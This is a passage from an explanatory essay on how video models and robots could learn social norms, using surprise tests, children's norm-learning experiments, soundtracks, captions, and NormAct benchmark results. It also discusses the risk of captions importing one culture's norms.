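- Decide in advance how many frames the model sees before predicting. Garrido and colleagues chose the number that worked best for each physical property, which shows what a model can do at its best but would make a false positive more likely here.
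- Check the training footage for captions and other on-screen text. A model that takes in only pixels may still have seen signs that say "Please wipe down the equipment".
- Add a harmless oddity, such as wiping the bench with the left foot. A model that distinguishes the forbidden from the unusual should be more surprised by a scowl after this than after a breach.

Real effects would be far smaller than the invented ones. In the object-permanence videos of IntPhys, an impossible event raised average surprise by about 0.008, from about 0.56, and the increase had a standard deviation of about 0.006 across pairs. If a social mismatch added a quarter as much, or 0.002, the interaction would be 0.004. With the same noise as in IntPhys, researchers would need about 40 stories for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. If social scenes were five times as noisy, they would need about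 1,000 stories, which is too many to film with actors but possible with animation.

As with the infants, a positive interaction would show only that the model expects certain reactions to certain conduct. It might reflect a simpler expectation that people who act alike get on well. The gym version is less open to that explanation, because the man hasn't used the bench yet and the two haven't acted alike.

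### A robot that collects towels

Suppose the gym buys a robot to collect used towels. Some towels on the benches are dirty and abandoned, but people have left others to save their places while they get water. The robot would finish fastest by taking them all.

An evaluator could set out 20 towels, five of them left to reserve a bench, and give the robot no instructions about them. The footage it learned from would have to include cues that distinguish these five from the rest, such as a water bottle beside the towel or a person glancing back at it. As in *NormGym*, success should mean both following the norm and finishing the job, so the evaluator should also count the used towels the robot collects.

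The evaluator should run some trials with the towels' owners watching and some with the room empty, and also give the robot the surprise test. A robot that takes a reserved towel may not know the norm if it fails this test, but if it passes, it evidently expects people to mind and needs a different remedy.

A model like V-JEPA can't do this job as it stands, because it predicts only as an observer and can't account for its own actions. A developer would first have to train it further on recordings of robots at work. The robot could also learn the norm from those recordings, since people who control a robot by hand will probably steer it away from a towel that is obviously in use. To tell whether the robot learned this from video or from its operators, the evaluator would need to run the surprise test before and after the extra training.

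## Adding words to video

If a robot keeps collecting towels left to reserve benches, the obvious remedy is to tell it that a towel on a bench can mean somebody is coming back. A developer can put those words in several places, such as the soundtrack of the training footage or an instruction the robot reads before entering the gym. Experiments with children show that a few sentences can change behavior a great deal, but not always.

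### What a sentence does for a child

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019), children in six societies, including Berlin, Phoenix and Shuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon, watched a video of a local adult describing a choice between keeping two rewards and giving one of them to an anonymous child. In one version, the adult called sharing "right" and keeping both "wrong". A second version reversed this, and in a third the adult said that both were "ok". The video didn't show anyone making the choice or reacting to anyone, so the children had only the adult's words to learn from.

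The children then made the choice themselves. Compared with the neutral video, the video in favour of sharing multiplied the odds of sharing (the chance that a child shares divided by the chance that she doesn't) by about 4.3, and the video in favour of keeping both multiplied them by a little over a third. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have a 65% chance after the video in favour of sharing and a 14% chance after the one in favour of keeping both. The pattern was much the same in all six societies, though it appeared by the age of four in Berlin and Phoenix and a few years later elsewhere.

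So the words worked whether they recommended generosity or selfishness. Captions are therefore convenient for a developer, but dangerous if they are wrong.

The children may also have treated the videos partly as instructions. Before the choice, the experimenters checked that the children remembered which option the adult had called right. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may have understood the video as a statement of what adults wanted.

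*Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) reports a second experiment, with less encouraging results, in which 603 children from the same six societies could give up one of their own tokens to take one from another player. The adult on the video now said whom it was good to punish. In La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, older children who heard that they should punish selfish players did so more often than those who heard that they should punish generous ones. The videos made no clear difference in Berlin or among the Shuar and the Wichí of Argentina, though the Shuar and Wichí samples were small. The videos did not persuade children in any of the six societies to punish generous players, even though the children had just correctly repeated that the adult called this good.

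House and colleagues suspect that the children's beliefs about punishing generosity were already too firm for a stranger's remark to change. An agent trained on a lot of footage also has prior expectations, and a few captions may not be enough to change them.

### "Most people" or "you should"

Sometimes a statement about what others do can supply what video lacks just as effectively as a statement about right and wrong. In a 2017 experiment, McAuliffe, Raihani and Dunham gave American children aged four to nine some candies to divide with another child. As Schroeder and colleagues describe it, the experimenter told some of them how much she thought they should give, and others how much she thought most children gave. The suggested share was either 80% or 20%. Children gave more after hearing the higher figure, and it made no difference whether the figure came as advice or as a report of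 what others do.

Two other studies found that the wording did matter. In *Modeling social norms increasingly influences costly sharing in middle childhood*, House and Tomasello tested 238 German children aged 6 to 11 with a video of an adult. Telling the children that one option was "the right thing" influenced them more than telling them that a rule required it or that most people chose it. In *Dictator Game Giving*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) found that suggesting a donation made adults more likely to give at least that amount, while stating the usual donation seemed to have no effect.

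House and Tomasello's explanation for the American result is that the experimenter was in the room and said both sentences herself, so children could have taken either one as a request. The children in the two studies also differed in age and country.

For a developer, a caption about right and wrong is a safer choice than one about what most people do. Footage already contains a good deal of evidence about what most people do, so a caption that repeats it adds little, but approval or disapproval is often missing. A child who hears that something is "right" usually wants to do the right thing, whereas the caption only changes what a video model predicts unless the developer also trains the model to act on it.

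Words can also change conduct without conveying anything new. Misch and Dunham (2021) mention an experiment by Blake and colleagues in which asking children how much they should share made them give more. Such reminders could make a large difference to younger children. In a Boston study that House and colleagues describe, three- and four-year-olds thought they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave 13%.

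Viewers can misunderstand a lesson even when a video states it aloud or acts it out. Mares and Acosta (2008), in *Be Kind to Three-Legged Dogs*, showed kindergarteners a cartoon about a three-legged dog whom other dogs at first avoid. Many of the children thought the lesson was about three-legged dogs rather than people who are different. In later work, the researchers found that short explanatory inserts helped. The children's mistake is similar to the problem of a learner who sees people scolded for dropping litter and can't tell how broadly the rule applies, which a caption that names only the case on screen doesn't resolve.

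### Five places to put the words

| Where the words go | What they add | What they cost | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soundtrack, kept in training | Complaints, praise and rules that people spoke at the time | More data to process, and recordings of private talk | The remark comes later, or off camera |
| Captions of conduct | Who did what, and sometimes to whose belongings | Somebody has to write or generate them | They leave out the fact that decides whether the act was a breach |
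| Captions that state norms | The rule, the reason or a judgement | People who know the local norms | They apply one group's norms to another |
| A language backbone | Most of the everyday norms found in text | It becomes hard to tell what the footage taught | The agent knows the norm but doesn't apply it to what it sees |
| Rules supplied when the agent acts | The custom of one particular place, without retraining | Somebody has to foresee the situation | The agent ignores the rule, or becomes too cautious to finish the job |

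These options depend on one another. An agent trained only on wordless video can't read a rule, so the last option requires a language component. Once a developer adds a language backbone for that purpose, the agent also has most of the norms in the fourth row, so the captions only need to cover what the backbone lacks.

### Keeping the soundtrack

The soundtrack is the easiest source of words, because it comes with the footage. If a woman says "Sorry, I'm using that" as a stranger reaches for her towel, viewers hear the remark at the same time as they see the action, and it makes clear what she is objecting to.

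MERLOT Reserve, which Zellers and colleagues released in 2022, was an early model that learned from frames, sound and transcripts together. They trained it on 20 million YouTube videos by hiding snippets of speech or sound and having the model pick the right snippet from a set of candidates. A model trained this way reduces its error by learning which remarks, including objections, go with which events.

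The researchers also found that training with sound improved the model's answers to questions about still images from films. Speech heard in training might therefore help a robot that later works in a silent room. But those questions tested many kinds of common sense, so the improvement may not have involved norms.

Newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni from 2025, also take in video and audio together. They start from a model already trained on text, which makes them more useful but makes it impossible to tell from their answers alone what the soundtrack contributed. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model on the same footage, one with sound and one without, and giving both the silent surprise test.

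Much commentary goes unrecorded, as when the owner of the towel complains later to a friend. Even when she speaks to the stranger, a transcript may mislead because it omits her tone. "Help yourself" is an invitation when she says it warmly but a rebuke when she says it through her teeth, so a developer who trains on transcripts alone discards part of the sanction. A model may also come to rely on the words, and a sharp drop in its scores on muted clips is a sign of this.

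### Rules, reminders and descriptions

*NormAct*, which uses simulated tasks with unstated norms, provides the best comparison of different kinds of added text. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the same 550 scenes with six versions of the instructions.

| Added to the instructions | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
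| A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules" | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A cue from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The broad reminder doubled compliance although it described nothing in the scene and gave no specific rule. Gemini must already have learned many of the norms but failed to apply them, rather like the children who shared more once somebody asked them what they should do.

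The database helped little, perhaps because the software retrieved the wrong norms, though the researchers didn't check how relevant the retrieved entries were. Retrieving whole cases similar to the clip helped GPT-4o somewhat more in *EgoNormia*.

The descriptions did nearly as well as the rules, but they were written by people who knew the norm and chose the one fact that mattered, such as a running tap or a person standing apart from a conversation. The description for a ball in somebody's bedroom even includes the sentence "You need to consider whether you should enter although the bedroom door is open," which comes close to stating the rule. A caption from someone asked only what is in the picture would probably help much less.

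### Where NormPredictor got its norms

NormPredictor, the model that wrote the cues, might look like evidence that a model can learn norms from pictures. Its training suggests otherwise:

1. The researchers wrote down a goal and a norm for each of the 11 kinds of task in the benchmark.
2. They had Seedance 2.0, a video generator, make 100 first-person images for each kind.
3. They gave each image, with the goal and the norm, to GPT-5.4, which wrote two sentences about the scene and the norm that applied.
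4. They checked the results by hand and trained a Qwen3-VL model with two billion parameters to produce the sentences from the image. They adjusted only its language part and left its vision part as it was.

The researchers therefore supplied the norms in words, and GPT-5.4 fitted them to the images. The study used no footage of real people. The gain in compliance from 21.6% to 50.2% is good evidence that captions stating norms help, but it doesn't show what video conveys without them.

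The test scenes were new, but they involved the same 11 norms, so NormPredictor mainly had to recognise which of them applied. It named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes, according to one researcher who read all 550 cues. It was right every time about offering an elderly person a seat but only 34% of the time about queueing. Nobody has shown that it could describe a norm outside those 11.

Correct cues did not guarantee correct behavior either. NormPredictor got the rule about private bedrooms right in 94% of scenes, but Gemini both followed the rule and found the ball in only 16%.

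To test whether the cues depended on the image, the researchers gave NormPredictor only the goal. With the resulting cues, Gemini still followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes, more than with no cue, but it completed both parts in only 15.8%. Some norms are easy to guess from the goal. For example, anyone who borrows a mop should put it back. But this comparison may exaggerate the value of the image. NormPredictor had always received an image in training, so it may have written poor cues without one because the input was unfamiliar.

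This approach needs little data and computing power when the norms are few and known in advance. The training used 1,100 images and four consumer graphics cards. The main difficulty is deciding which norms to include.

### When the agent has the rule and still gets it wrong

Across all three models in *NormAct*, stating the rule helped with some norms far more than with others.

| Task | Followed the norm, no cue | Followed the norm, told the rule | Did both, no cue | Did both, told the rule |
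|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 71.3% | 0.7% | 47.3% |
| Putting a shared mop back | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 42.7% |
| Crossing at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 29.3% |

The models hardly ever put the mop back unless the instructions mentioned it. By contrast, telling them to use the crosswalk changed almost nothing, so they probably had trouble finding the crosswalk or planning a route over it.

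The third row shows the drawback of applying a rule too readily. More agents avoided interrupting anyone, but fewer both followed the norm and got directions. A gym robot told to "never take a towel from a bench" would fail in the same way, because it would leave every dirty towel there.

Comparing versions of the instructions can also help a developer choose a remedy, as long as the agent can read:

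- If a broad reminder is enough, the agent has the norm and needs training in using it.
- If it needs a description of the scene, it is missing or misjudging what it sees.
- If only the rule helps, it probably lacks the norm, and captions or rules can supply it.
- If even the rule doesn't help, more words are unlikely to, and the developer should look at how the agent plans and moves.

The first two cases seem to be the common ones for an agent with a language backbone. An agent trained on wordless video is more likely to lack the norm, or at least the word for it.

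### Captions that describe the act and omit the norm

Suppose a woman picks up her own towel from a bench in one clip, and a stranger takes it in another. An annotator who sees each clip for a few seconds may give both the same caption, "A person picks up a towel." A model that learns to write captions adjusts its weights to reduce the error

L = −log p(caption | clip)

which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the caption that the clip actually has. Since both clips have the same caption, the model gains nothing by noticing whose towel it is. Models that learn by matching clips to captions may fare worse, because their training pulls both clips towards the same sentence and so towards each other. Captions can therefore teach a model to ignore a difference that the footage shows.

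Reporting bias makes such captions likely, but annotators can write better ones if they are asked who owns the towel and whether anyone would mind.

One sign of the problem is that a model describes a breach accurately but predicts the same reaction to it as to the harmless version. A developer can also check for the problem before training by asking people who know the norm to read a sample of captions, without the clips, and identify which describe a breach. If they can't tell, a model won't be able to tell from the captions alone either. The sample should include captions of clips known to show breaches, because otherwise they may find none only because there were none.

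Careful captions are expensive to write by hand. A million hours of video, roughly what V-JEPA 2 trained on, contains 240 million clips of 15 seconds. At a minute per caption, one person would need four million hours, or about 2,000 years of full-time work. Developers can pay people to caption only the clips in which someone visibly objects and leave the rest uncaptioned, but most will be tempted to have a model write the captions.

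### Captions that bring norms from elsewhere

A customer in a Tokyo noodle shop slurps his soup, and nobody looks up. A captioning model that learned about table manners mostly from American text might write that he "eats noisily, ignoring the other diners". A second model trained on that caption would learn that he had broken a norm, although slurping is acceptable by local standards.

*VideoNorms* suggests that such errors could be common, since its annotators changed Gemini's drafts much more often for Chinese shows than for American ones. Some of those changes probably corrected other kinds of mistake, but a developer who didn't use annotators would have kept all the mistakes. Translating the captions wouldn't help, because a fluent Japanese sentence can still express an American judgement.

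Norms often differ within a country. After the sharing game, House and colleagues asked adults in seven of their eight societies whether the video in favour of sharing or the one in favour of keeping both rewards was more correct. In Pune, and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, opinion was almost evenly divided. A caption that called keeping both rewards wrong would misrepresent the views of roughly half the people there, even if a local person had written it. It would be safer to write "the other diners seem to expect him to share" than "he is being selfish", because the first sentence makes clear whose norm it is and allows for a different one elsewhere.

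Zhao and colleagues warn that their own norms are not universal and that a wrong cue may misdirect an agent. Children followed the video in favour of selfishness, which suggests that a learner won't necessarily resist such a cue.

A developer can check for imported norms by having people from each region correct a sample of the captions and comparing how often they change a judgement. The developer can also give the captioning model the same clip several times, naming a different country in the prompt each time. If the judgement never changes, the model may be applying one standard everywhere. If it changes with every country named, whatever the people in the clip do, the model is probably relying on stereotypes.

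The developer can also check the captions against the footage. Suppose a tenth of real breaches draw a visible reaction, as in the made-up post office, and the captions mark 50 diners as rude. If all 50 were real breaches, the chance of seeing no reaction in any of the clips would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Some norms go unenforced, so a lack of reactions doesn't prove that the captions are wrong, but it gives the developer a good reason to ask somebody in Tokyo.
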